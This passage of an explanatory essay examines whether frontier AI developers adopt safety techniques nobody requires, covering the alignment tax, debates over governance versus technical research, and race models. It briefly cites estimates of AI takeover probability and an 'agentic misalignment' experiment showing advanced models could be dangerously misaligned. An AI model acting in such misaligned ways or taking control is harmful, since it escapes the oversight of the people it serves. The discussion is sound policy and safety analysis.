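# Whether AI developers use safety techniques that nothing requires them to use

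## What the adoption problem is

The adoption problem is whether frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, will use safety techniques that nobody requires them to use. Much AI safety research is technical and produces these techniques, which are methods, tools or procedures that make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Examples include a way of training a model to refuse to help with weapons and a test that catches a model deceiving its users. Frontier developers decide which techniques to use in their models, and the law doesn't require many of them.

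The question tends to come up when people argue about where effort should go. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, tlevin's *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (2022) urged people early in their careers to try technical research first. It argued that policy was very unlikely to stop the development of human-level AI permanently, so success would ultimately depend on somebody solving the technical problem. Locke_USA, a commenter with more than three years in policy work, replied that even a full solution would need every relevant developer to adopt it, and that in nuclear safety the gap between having a measure and using it had lasted decades.

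tlevin then passed on an answer heard from a speaker who had little faith in policy. The leading companies already want to build a system that does what they intend and doesn't kill them. Show them how, with a proof that it works, and they will say thanks and build it that way. If you can't show them that, you haven't got a solution. Locke_USA thought this assumed a great deal: that the danger is plain to everyone, that nobody suspects the proposed fix of being sabotage, and that there is time to talk it over. In an international crisis, or a race between companies in which the fix costs some performance, any of these could fail. Another commenter, Jay Bailey, pulled two questions apart. Will the developer who first builds human-level AI use the solution? And will nobody ever build such a system without it? Bailey was optimistic about the first developer and left the other question open.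 By May 2023 tlevin had withdrawn the post's advice, having come to think governance more tractable than it had seemed and alignment research less so. (Some people go further and hold that technical work has no value except through governance, a claim with its own critics.)

### From a result to its use

Adoption here means using a technique on the systems where the risk arises, including those a company runs only for its own staff. Publishing or praising the technique doesn't count.

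Several things must happen before a research result is put to that kind of use. The technique must exist in a form that works on current models. The people who train those models must know about it, believe in it, and have the resources to use it. They must then use it, which requires a decision by someone with authority, perhaps close to a launch date. They must also use it properly, since a monitor stops very little if nobody follows up on its alarms. Finally, every developer who matters must do all of this.

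Some invented numbers show how quickly the losses pile up. Suppose a technique removes 80% of a risk wherever developers use it well. Half of frontier systems have it, and their developers implement it at 60% quality, meaning that they get six-tenths of the possible benefit. The share of the total risk that it removes is then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24,

or 24%. Raise coverage to 95%, leave everything else alone, and the share becomes about 46%. Now suppose that researchers had perfected the technique instead, so that it removed all of the risk where developers used it well. With coverage still at half and quality still at 60%, the total would reach only 30%. The factors multiply, so a brilliant technique that nobody uses removes nothing, and neither does a useless one that everybody uses.

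This calculation assumes that every system is equally risky, which is probably too optimistic. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026), a forum post, assumes that cautious companies will adopt more outside safety standards than reckless ones. If so, the technique mostly reaches the systems that need it least. If the half of systems that use it account for only a fifth of the risk, the technique, working just as well, removes just under 10% of the total risk.

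Average coverage is an even worse guide to risk when a single accident can cause a catastrophe. Suppose four careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing one, a careless fifth has a 10% chance, and their accidents are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.9, or about 13.5%. If the four careful developers adopt a perfect technique and use it perfectly, coverage is 80%, but the chance of catastrophe falls only to 10%, a cut of about a quarter. If only the careless developer does so, coverage is 20%, but the chance falls to just under 4%. Average coverage is a fair guide for harms made up of many small incidents, such as fraud, provided the systems are about equally risky, but for a harm that nobody recovers from, it matters a great deal which developers don't adopt the technique.

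### The alignment tax

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Whatever a developer gives up by making a system safer is usually called the alignment tax. According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the researcher Paul Christiano made the term popular. LessWrong's *alignment tax* describes a range from no tax, where the aligned system performs as well as any other, to the extreme where aligning the system destroys all its performance, so that a developer can have an unaligned system or none.

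The tax can take the form of lost time, money, computing power or lost usefulness. Kokotajlo (2020) made a similar division in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asking whether a safe system could compete on performance, cost and date of arrival. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave rough figures for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback to follow instructions. He guessed that developing InstructGPT had cost between 5 and 20% of what GPT-3 cost. Most of that cost doesn't grow with the size of the model, so the same work on a much larger model would take a smaller share of the budget. The process took about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike expected about three for later models, since OpenAI could reuse much of the code and data. But he noted that more capable models will at some point need different techniques,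 and the earlier savings will then no longer help.

Lost usefulness is harder to price. Leike's suggestion was to convert it into computing power, by asking how much more computation the safer model needs at the time of use to match the other one. If it must always write two answers and keep the better, the tax is 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike's own figure is 40%, which counts the answer the model would have had to write anyway.)

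The tax can also be negative, when the safer system is the better product. On average, people preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the ordinary GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A raw language model is awkward to use because nobody has trained it to be helpful, and the alignment work fixed that. Leike added that the comparison left out content restrictions, which can make a model less useful when it refuses a legitimate request.

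How much tax a developer can bear depends partly on whether customers can switch to a rival's system. Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had. The rivals were more widely used, but the products also differed in other ways, and Leike claimed only a correlation. A developer may be able to bear a much higher tax on AI it uses internally, where there are no customers to lose. If it uses AI to do the safety research for its next model, and that work would cost 1% of the model's budget before the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to only 11% of the budget.

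David Krueger (2023), a machine-learning researcher, said in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* that he hated the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer pays and then has an aligned system. Much of the time and effort goes into finding out whether the system is safe, and people who speak of a negative tax tend to leave that out. Krueger's example was human oversight. An organisation may take weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, whereas an AI system working on its own successor might take milliseconds.

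[Correction: strike the stray words "I think..." just before this bracket.] InstructGPT's popularity with customers is no guide to a cost of that kind.

### Lowering the tax and getting it paid

Christiano split the task in two. Researchers can lower the tax by making safe systems nearly as cheap and capable as unsafe ones, or someone can get developers to accept the tax. He describes this division most fully in Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, where he calls the two parts "technical" and "social". He thinks any solution needs some of both, and that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

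The essay measures a safe system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task. A safe system costs about 11% more at 90% efficiency and ten times as much at 10% efficiency. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that society can handle a 10% gap, but pretty unlikely that it can handle a tenfold one. Modest social measures might make up for the small gap, such as engineers preferring to work for safer projects or the most efficient jurisdictions making life slightly harder for unsafe ones. A tenfold gap would require tight controls across the world, and he would be surprised if governments managed them. He therefore advises researchers to aim for a good solution, because he values going from 10% to 90% efficiency more than going from 1% to 10%. He sees no need to pursue the last 10%.

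Large productivity gaps are dangerous, on this account, because those who don't adopt the safety techniques gain influence over time. Christiano estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply its owners' share of influence by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade, so coverage that started at 95% would soon fall. His estimates come from a deliberately crude model, and the essay does not measure how large a gap a society can bear.

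In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Christiano gave a reason for doing technical work that doesn't depend on optimism about developers. It seemed to him that people's behaviour, including how much they invest in safety and whether they can reach agreements, was a larger source of uncertainty than any research done in advance. But 10% more research would be very easy to bring about, while a comparable change in behaviour would be "a kind of epic project". He also doubted that competition was the only cause of the problem. Without competition, he guessed, the problem might be a third as large, because people would still want the benefits of AI soon.

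### No pressure, incentives and mandates

A developer may accept the tax without outside pressure, because its leaders fear an accident or because the safer model sells better. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, hopes such voluntary adoption will achieve a good deal. He told Robert Wiblin that a company that chooses its measures well can get very large safety benefits for a very small tax, and other companies might copy such measures.

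An incentive is anything short of a legal duty that makes adopting a safety technique financially worthwhile for a developer. Customers may ask for test results before they buy, or an insurer may charge less to companies that run the tests. Liability is also an incentive, even though courts enforce it, because a company that must pay for the damage it causes is still free to skip the technique and risk having to pay.

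A mandate removes that freedom by imposing a legal duty to use a technique or reach a safety standard, with a penalty for failing. Its main attraction is that it reaches careless developers, who won't act out of goodwill and may not respond enough to incentives. It doesn't guarantee quality, since a company can technically comply by running a required test badly. Regulators also need a technique or standard to require. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* lists trying out policies that regulators could later impose as one way a frontier company can reduce risk, so a technique that one developer adopts voluntarily may become a duty for the rest.

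Krueger doubts that self-interest will be enough to make developers guard against the gravest risks. For example, a system might earn its developer a billion dollars but have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The developer would keep the money, but the expected toll would be about 8,000 lives, almost all of them other people's.

Several kinds of evidence help show whether AI developers use safety techniques voluntarily. Economic models can show under what conditions a self-interested developer would not use a technique, but not whether those conditions hold. Experiments show how volunteers trade safety for speed when the stakes are small. Transport and cybersecurity have long records of actual adoption, though both industries differ from AI. Scorecards track what AI developers disclose, and case reports cover particular decisions, mostly ones that became public. Employees can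 describe such decisions from the inside, but each has seen them from only one position in one company.

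## The argument that technical work depends on governance, and the replies

The dependence claim is that technical safety work has value only to the extent that governance brings about its use. Governance here means mandates and incentives that come from outside the company. The argument for the claim goes like this:

1. A safety technique reduces risk only if developers use it on the systems that could do harm.
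2. Using it usually means paying an alignment tax.
3. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, so the developer's own interest doesn't justify the full cost.
4. A developer that pays the cost anyway loses ground to rivals that don't.
5. So without governance, the developers who matter won't use the technique.
6. So without governance, work on the technique doesn't reduce risk.

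Krueger makes the third point in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, calling safety a common good. The argument is weakest at the step immediately after the fourth point. A developer that would bear only 1% of the harm still gains from a technique that costs almost nothing, and may use it whether or not the law requires it. The argument is therefore much stronger for expensive techniques than for cheap ones.

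People also hold different versions of the argument. The strong version is that technical work is worth nothing without governance. A weaker version is that each makes the other more valuable. Some people argue instead that governance depends on technical work, because a regulator can't require a technique that doesn't exist. Others think that technical work without governance makes things worse.

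### Whether developers adopt good ideas by themselves

Suppose that all systems are equally risky. Let T be the share of the risk that a technique removes where developers use it well, u the share of systems on which they would use it unforced, and g the further share that governance would add. The technique then removes

T × (u + g)

of the total risk. The strong version amounts to saying that u is zero.

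Some advocates of governance disagree. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) that the central problem is developers' bad incentives. He wrote that executives get a larger share of the gains from an early release than of the harm, and that similar incentives once led companies to sell cars without seat belts and children's pyjamas that caught fire. A commenter replied, much as tlevin's speaker had, that the leading companies would use an affordable solution to alignment, since human extinction would make their shares worthless. The commenter added that many people think finding such a solution is a better bet than trying to out-lobby an industry that is raising hundreds of billions of dollars.

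Green-Lowe granted the main point, agreeing that "industry will spontaneously adopt most of the good technical AI safety ideas" soon after their invention. The post objected to too much policy research and too little advocacy, not to technical work. The concession is striking, but Green-Lowe gave no evidence for it, and it did not weaken the post's argument. It also seems to conflict with the seat belt example. The two may be consistent if most "good" ideas are cheap to adopt, while holding back a finished model for more testing stays expensive however good the tests are. Green-Lowe's proposals address that decision by requiring a company to check with somebody else, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model.

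Charbel, who runs the think tank CeSIA, takes nearly the opposite view of companies' behavior. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) argues that good practices already exist but companies don't seem to adopt them under competitive pressure, so enforcement is needed. Charbel quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who has come to think that about 40 measures, none of them apparently very hard, would probably remove much of the risk from misalignment. But Shlegeris has also become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or desire to implement. Charbel warns readers to discount the post's argument because CeSIA does the kind of advocacy the post recommends.

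One of Charbel's own examples suggests that developers' use of safety techniques depends on more than incentives. Constitutional classifiers are filters that screen users' requests and a model's answers to block dangerous material. More than a year after the research came out, nobody had built a ready-to-use library of such techniques, so the small safety team at each company had to rebuild them. Charbel would like engineers to write a shared library that Chinese developers or the French company Mistral could easily adopt, which would raise u without any law.

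A single clear case could refute the strong version. A developer would have to use a technique that puts it at some disadvantage, on the systems where the risk arises, without a law requiring it or a customer or insurer asking for it. Such a case can be hard to establish, because the company may be preparing for a law it expects or trying to prevent one. One case would also show only that u is above zero, and u could still be very small.

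### How technical work and governance multiply

If developers adopt some techniques without being required to, the natural position to fall back on is the partial version of the argument. With invented values of T = 0.8, u = 0.3 and g = 0.5, the technique removes 24% of the risk without governance and 64% with it. If researchers then raise T to 0.9, the technique removes another 3 percentage points of the risk without governance and another 8 with it, so governance makes the same research more than twice as valuable.

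Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, guessed at the chance that AI systems take over under different degrees of political will. The chance is 7% under Plan A, which has a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown. It is about 45% under Plan D, where a small team inside the company works on safety with limited computing power, and 75% under Plan E, where there is almost no dedicated effort. By these figures, a handful of people inside each company lower the risk by about 30 percentage points without any new law, which contradicts the strong version of the argument. Moving from Plan D to Plan A lowers it by about another 38 points. Charbel reports that Greenblatt later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, which shrinks that second reduction to about 26 points.

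These are one researcher's tentative estimates, and they can't settle much. Charbel cites them as a reason for more advocacy, while Greenblatt concluded that effort should go mainly into Plans C and D, which assume little political will. Both conclusions are consistent with multiplying the two factors, because the choice also depends on how much a given amount of work can change each one, and a large potential gain from governance is no reason to pursue it if nobody can bring it about.

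The partial version would be doubtful if developers used a technique no more, or no better, after a mandate than before, or if governance did as much good with poor techniques as with excellent ones. The second condition holds in one case, when a government successfully forbids a dangerous kind of system. The ban reduces the risk even if T is zero, so governance doesn't always need technical work in the way that technical work needs users.

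### Casper and the critics

In a March 2025 essay, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that institutions are the scarce factor in AI safety, and that safety is an unending struggle to keep them in order. He argued that alignment is enough for safety only if the combined effects of many systems cause no catastrophe and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. He thought both conditions highly uncertain. He compared AI to nuclear technology, which reliably generates electricity or destroys cities as its users wish, while the world remains in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons.

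Judging by past wars and engineering disasters, Casper also thought an AI catastrophe would be very unlikely to start with people who were following the best safety practices of their time. Better alignment might even add to the danger by bringing powerful AI sooner and making it more useful to people who want to do harm.

Steven Byrnes, who works mainly on technical alignment, replied that the problem is still unsolved and that no institution can do without a solution. Otherwise the world ends up with a profitable recipe for powerful AI systems that don't care whether humans live, and more and more people get hold of it. Byrnes argued that to avoid extinction, humanity must either never build superintelligence, or work out adequate practices and make sure that everyone relevant follows them, and considered every part of this very hard. But Byrnes thought it would be crazy to stop inventing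 good practices because people might not follow them. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses under weak precautions, but that doesn't make BSL-4, the strictest standard of laboratory containment, a waste of time. Byrnes argued that one group should make BSL-4 cheap and easy to use while another campaigns for its use.

Casper agreed that it is good to have BSL-4, and said the essay was aimed at frontier companies and their allies, who give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies. The main disagreement is over how hard alignment will be. In another answer, Casper thought it more likely than not that people are already good enough at it, whereas Byrnes expects future AI to differ from today's in ways that make the problem much harder. In terms of the formula, Casper thinks T is already high. If T is 0.9 and developers use the techniques on 30% of systems, another ten points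 of coverage remove 9% of the risk, and another ten points of technique remove only 3%. If T is 0.1 for the systems that matter, as somebody with Byrnes's worries might suppose, ten points of coverage remove just 1%, so improving the technique, which still removes 3%, helps more.

The answer to Casper's question about best practices can't show whether Casper or Byrnes is right. Byrnes also thought it unlikely that a catastrophe would start with people following the best practices, and still expected superintelligence to cause extinction. If hardly anyone follows the practices, most accidents will happen to people who don't, whether or not the practices would have worked. A serious failure at a developer that had applied every known measure would be evidence against Casper's view, while a series of failures that each resulted from skipping a known measure would support it, at least for systems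 of that generation. In the earlier essay *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI*, Casper took a position much closer to Byrnes's, listing success at alignment among the things that any lasting solution needs, while arguing that establishing such a solution would be largely a governance problem.

Another critic objected to the word "unending", arguing that systems much smarter than people would transform institutions, because greater intelligence solves most coordination problems. The hard period would then last a few decades at most, and much of the work in it would be technical. Casper suspected that this argument relied on human institutions losing control to some small regime, which the critic denied. Neither had evidence about how such systems would affect institutions, and there may be none until the systems exist.

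### Rules need something to require

The reverse argument is that governance depends on technical work. A rule requiring companies to use a safety technique works only if the technique exists, companies can afford it, and inspectors can tell whether it has been used properly. Fuel-economy standards, for instance, depend on a test that gives the same car roughly the same score each time. If AI has no such tests, even legislators who want to act may have little to put in the law.

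Anthropic has described a similar experience. In 2023 it published a safety framework, a policy on the safeguards it would apply when its models reached stated levels of capability. It hoped that evidence of a model crossing one of those levels would help persuade governments and other developers to act. Anthropic (2026) reported that by February 2026 this had mostly not happened. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

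Better measurement might not have been enough, since Anthropic also blames a political climate hostile to regulation. But the company's account includes a success that fits the reverse version, in which practice comes before rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require frontier developers to publish frameworks of this kind. For the most demanding safeguards, Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from the most capable state hackers. RAND called that level of security "currently not possible", so no developer could comply with a law that required it today.

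Green-Lowe thinks the lack of knowledge is a poor excuse for delay, because a duty to get a second opinion before release needs no new invention. A workable technique also doesn't guarantee a rule. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is ordering a dangerous sequence. Charbel points out that there was still no mandate to do this in mid-2026, although people had long advocated one, it would be fairly cheap, and the American government's AI Action Plan mentions it. This doesn't refute the reverse version of the argument, which is only that rules need techniques.

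Charbel also thinks governance depends on technical work. Independent tests and incident reports would supply the evidence for stricter rules, but companies won't volunteer data that could justify constraining them, so getting the measurements may take a mandate. But research can also create political will directly. Charbel shows policymakers an experiment on "agentic misalignment" in every presentation because he considers it the best demonstration that the most advanced models could be dangerously misaligned. Research of this kind is useful even if developers adopt nothing from it.

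If a regulator set a safety target that no existing technique could meet, and companies then found a way to meet it, that would count against the reverse version of the argument, because the rule would have produced the technique.

### How safety research could make things worse

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* has the fullest statement of the backfire version ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). It has four premises:

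1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster than those with less capable AI.
2. Cautious developers, who hold to higher safety standards, improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to kill everyone.
4. Without a strong advocacy and policy movement, cautious developers will adopt more of the standards that come out of safety research than reckless ones will.

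In the bad scenario, which the post treats as the present one, research is strong and policy is weak. Researchers keep showing that more safeguards are necessary, but only cautious developers add them, so reckless developers pull ahead. The leaders then attract more investment and use their better AI to help build the next model, until the cautious developers are almost irrelevant. In the mediocre scenario, research and policy are both weak. Cautious developers run only their own checks, which slow them so little that one of them could still take the lead through luck or a breakthrough. In the good scenario, research and policy are both strong. Regulators enforce safety standards on every developer, those that fail checks have to slow down, and researchers gain time. The post recommends spending more on lobbying and policy, ideally without cutting research budgets.

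None of the scenarios combines strong policy with weak research, though one that did would help show which of the two affects the outcome. If governance depends on technical work, rather than the reverse, the result in that scenario would be disappointing, because regulators would have power but little worth requiring.

Even if all four premises are true, research might still reduce the total risk, because it makes the cautious developers safer. Suppose that only the leading developer can cause a catastrophe, and that the chance is 10% if a cautious developer leads and 30% if a reckless one does. With even odds on who leads, the risk is 20%. Now let research halve the cautious developer's risk to 5%. If the chance that a cautious developer leads drops to q, the total becomes

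0.05q + 0.30(1 − q) = 0.30 − 0.25q,

which is above 20% only if q is below 40%. If the reckless developer picks up a little of the research too, so that its risk falls from 30% to 27%, q must drop below about 32% before the research does harm. With these invented numbers, a slight handicap wouldn't be enough. The cautious developer has to lose a good part of its chance of leading.

### Do higher standards slow a developer down?

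The author calls the second premise "perhaps the weakest", and four of the post's five caveats concern it. Investors might prefer safe companies, because a public failure could scare other investors away. Reckless developers might suffer failures that set them back further than caution would have. Research could make safety testing so cheap that its cost wouldn't matter. Businesses worried about leaked data might buy from the safer company.

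The author answers each of these points. If investors cared, they would already be funding safety work and pressing for stronger rules. An advanced misaligned system might show no sign of trouble until it is too late to learn from a setback. Investors might avoid cautious companies even if testing were cheap, for fear of wasting money. And the safety that business customers pay for may have little to do with preventing human extinction. The remaining caveat is that every developer might adopt at least some of the research, so that even the worst ends up safer than the median one would have been without it.

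There are some good reasons to believe the premise. Tests use computing power, and after a failed test developers may spend weeks tracing the fault and retraining the model. Cautious developers may also refuse lucrative contracts. The post's example is Anthropic's dispute with the American defence department and the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, which stopped federal contractors from using its products.

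But the results so far don't show much of a slowdown. The post itself acknowledges that the top companies have similar capabilities despite their differences on safety, though it expresses doubt that this will last. Anthropic reports that it introduced its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, without waiting for others, "at reasonable costs". It gives no figure, and it has an interest in calling the costs reasonable. It also warns that the costs may not be reasonable for the safeguards that more capable models will need.

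The premise should specify how much working time a developer loses to safety. A developer that loses 2% is about three weeks behind after three years, and one that loses 25% is nine months behind. In the mediocre scenario, luck can make up for a small gap, so the argument requires a loss closer to 25%, unless AI has begun to speed up its own development so much that three weeks is a serious lead.

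The backfire argument has another gap, because its premise compares cautious developers with reckless ones, while its conclusion is about the effect of additional research. If a cautious developer already spends three weeks on a test and researchers cut that to three days, the research helps the developer catch up with its reckless competitors. The argument fits research that finds new reasons for caution much better than research that makes existing precautions quicker or easier, and a large part of technical safety research tries to do the latter.

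Anthropic, a frontier developer, now uses a similar argument to explain its own policy. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went on without them, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Some of those recommendations were unilateral commitments in the old policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

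Some of Anthropic's promises now depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall precautions, again delaying if necessary. If one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but it won't necessarily delay anything. These conditions are useful evidence that fear of falling behind can change what a cautious developer promises, but weaker evidence that the fear is justified, since a company in a race has a reason to want looser commitments.

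A law would not necessarily solve the problem either. A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion of the change, quoted an older warning that regulation could be too hard to enforce on all developers, so only the responsible ones would comply.

If the backfire version is right, cautious developers should fall further behind as they adopt more safeguards. That prediction fails if the developers with the strictest standards stay at the front for years while those standards rise, or if reckless rivals adopt the same techniques soon afterwards.

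### Making a dangerous system fit to release

Safety research could also do harm without any race. *When is AI safety research harmful*, an EA Forum post, points out that nobody can sell a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. Safety research that removes such faults makes the robot profitable and therefore more likely to be released. That is fine if the robot is then safe, but not if a different kind of danger remains and stays hidden until the system becomes much more capable.

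Suppose a company will release a system if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 5%, though a decision that counted everyone's interests would require 0.1%. If the company puts the chance at 20%, it withholds the system, which then poses no risk to the public. If research cuts the chance to 4%, the company releases the system and exposes the public to that risk. According to the post, this is most likely when alignment is very hard, decision-makers don't realise it, and partial safety work does little to prevent the worst failure. Research looks much better if each improvement makes the eventual failure less severe. The post recommends continuing safety research in the meantime because a research programme is easier to stop than to start. A commenter doubted that it would be easy to stop once people's salaries depend on it.

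A mandate to use the technique wouldn't prevent this, since the company in the example uses it willingly. To prevent it, a rule would have to set the acceptable level of risk. If developers regularly held back systems that behaved well in testing because they couldn't rule out a rarer and much worse failure, that would be evidence against the whole worry.

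## Economic models of why a developer would leave a technique unused

Economists and AI researchers have modeled the two pressures behind the dependence claim, which are harm that falls on outsiders and competition from rivals that skip the technique. A small game with invented numbers can show how the competitive pressure works.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both use a safety technique, or both skip it, each wins half the time. If only one skips it, that developer is faster and wins 70% of the time. A disaster would cost each developer L, whoever caused it, and each developer that uses the technique cuts the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points.

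Skipping the technique raises a developer's chance of winning by 20 points, from 50% to 70% if the rival uses it and from 30% to 50% if the rival doesn't. That is worth 20. It also makes the disaster 10 points more likely, which costs 0.1L. Both developers therefore skip the technique whenever L is below 200. If L is 150, and the chance of disaster is 30% when nobody uses the technique, each developer can expect the following:

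| | Rival uses the technique | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer uses it** | 35 | 0 |
| **Developer skips it** | 40 | 5 |

Each developer gets 5 more by skipping the technique, whatever its rival does, so both skip it and get 5 each, although they would get 35 each if both used it. Neither developer has misjudged the danger. Both would welcome a rule that bound them equally, but an unenforced promise wouldn't help, because either could still gain 5 by breaking it.

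If researchers halve the slowdown the technique causes, a developer who alone skips it wins only 60% of the time. Skipping is then worth 10, and the threshold falls to 100. With L at 150, both developers now use the technique without any law or agreement, but with L at 80 they still skip it. With the original slowdown, making the technique twice as effective, so that each user cuts the chance of disaster by 20 points, would also lower the threshold to 100. Developers have more reason to use a technique that works better, so T (the technique's effectiveness) and u (its unforced use) are less separate than the earlier formula suggested.

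Techniques that slow development less shrink the range in which governance is needed, but some of that range remains as long as the technique slows development at all. The range also grows with the prize. If the prize rises to 1,000, the original threshold rises to 2,000, and researchers would have to remove nine-tenths of the slowdown to get back to 200. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found something similar in a more elaborate model, in which restraint can sometimes last. In their model, faster safety progress favours restraint, but a race remains possible even when safety progresses almost as fast as AI development.

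### Choosing how safe to be

Real developers can also use a technique only partially. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. Each team also has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and the team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions do not make it safer.

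A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, losing the race is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows how capable either team is, and start both at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by one point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.008. But it was going to win half the time anyway, and those victories are now one point more likely to end in disaster, which costs it 0.005. The cut pays, the rival has the same reason to make one, and both keep cutting until the gain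 and the loss are equal. That happens at a safety level of 0.5, so half of these races end in disaster. For n teams, the chance of disaster is

1 − µ/(en),

or zero if µ is at least as large as en.

With five teams, the risk rises to 80%. Each team then wins only a fifth of the time, so it suffers less often from its own recklessness, but skipping precautions improves its odds of winning by as much as before. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60% with five.

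Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about µ, which measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety, because the technology largely determines it. They suggested steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gains little. Lowering the alignment tax would have much the same effect. Halving the speed a team loses by being fully safe would be equivalent to doubling µ, and would cut the risk from 50% to zero with two teams but only from 80% to 60% with five. Techniques that slow developers little may therefore be enough only when there are few competitors.

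A less expected result concerns information. If every team knows how capable the others are, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows, and a close rival leaves it very little room. In the example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. (Position mattered to human players too: in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.)

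An enmity close to 1 fits a race in which the winner takes everything. It fits today's market less well, since several frontier developers have sold competing AI systems for years. The danger in this model is therefore greatest if developers come to believe that one system will decide the race permanently.

### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, when the same industry resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

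Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it, but firms still race. This can be rational. In an invented example, being first is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe would cost every firm 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe is 15% whoever builds the system. The firm that gets there first can expect 85 − 150 = −65, so every firm would be better off if nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out still has an expected loss of 150. A firm that races with a 50% chance of winning can expect 42.5 − 150 = −107.5, which is a smaller loss than if it stayed out.

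A worse catastrophe doesn't change this. If the catastrophe causes a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 1,500 for a firm that stays out and 1,457.5 for one that races. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect": a loss that a player would suffer equally whether it or its rival deploys first does not affect its decision about when to deploy. In the two-developer game, however, a large enough L deters developers from skipping the technique, because each one lowers the risk by using it. So fear of disaster restrains a developer only if the developer thinks its own restraint would make a disaster less likely. A developer that says "If we don't build it, somebody worse will" is in effect claiming that its restraint wouldn't reduce the risk.

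These firms have good reason to ask for rules, because each would prefer that nobody raced but none gains by stopping alone. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Bueno de Mesquita said that companies may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. That would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI while spending billions on building it. But a company might also call for regulation to look responsible or to get rules that hurt its competitors more. Support for a specific rule that would slow the company itself is better evidence that it wants to reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety than a general call for regulation is.

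In this model, giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer as well as faster when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms put some of those resources into safety. Above that number, more resources raise the risk. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce risk in a crowded industry but increase it in one with few firms. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors typically improves overall safety, but that subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often reduces it.

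### The contest and external harm

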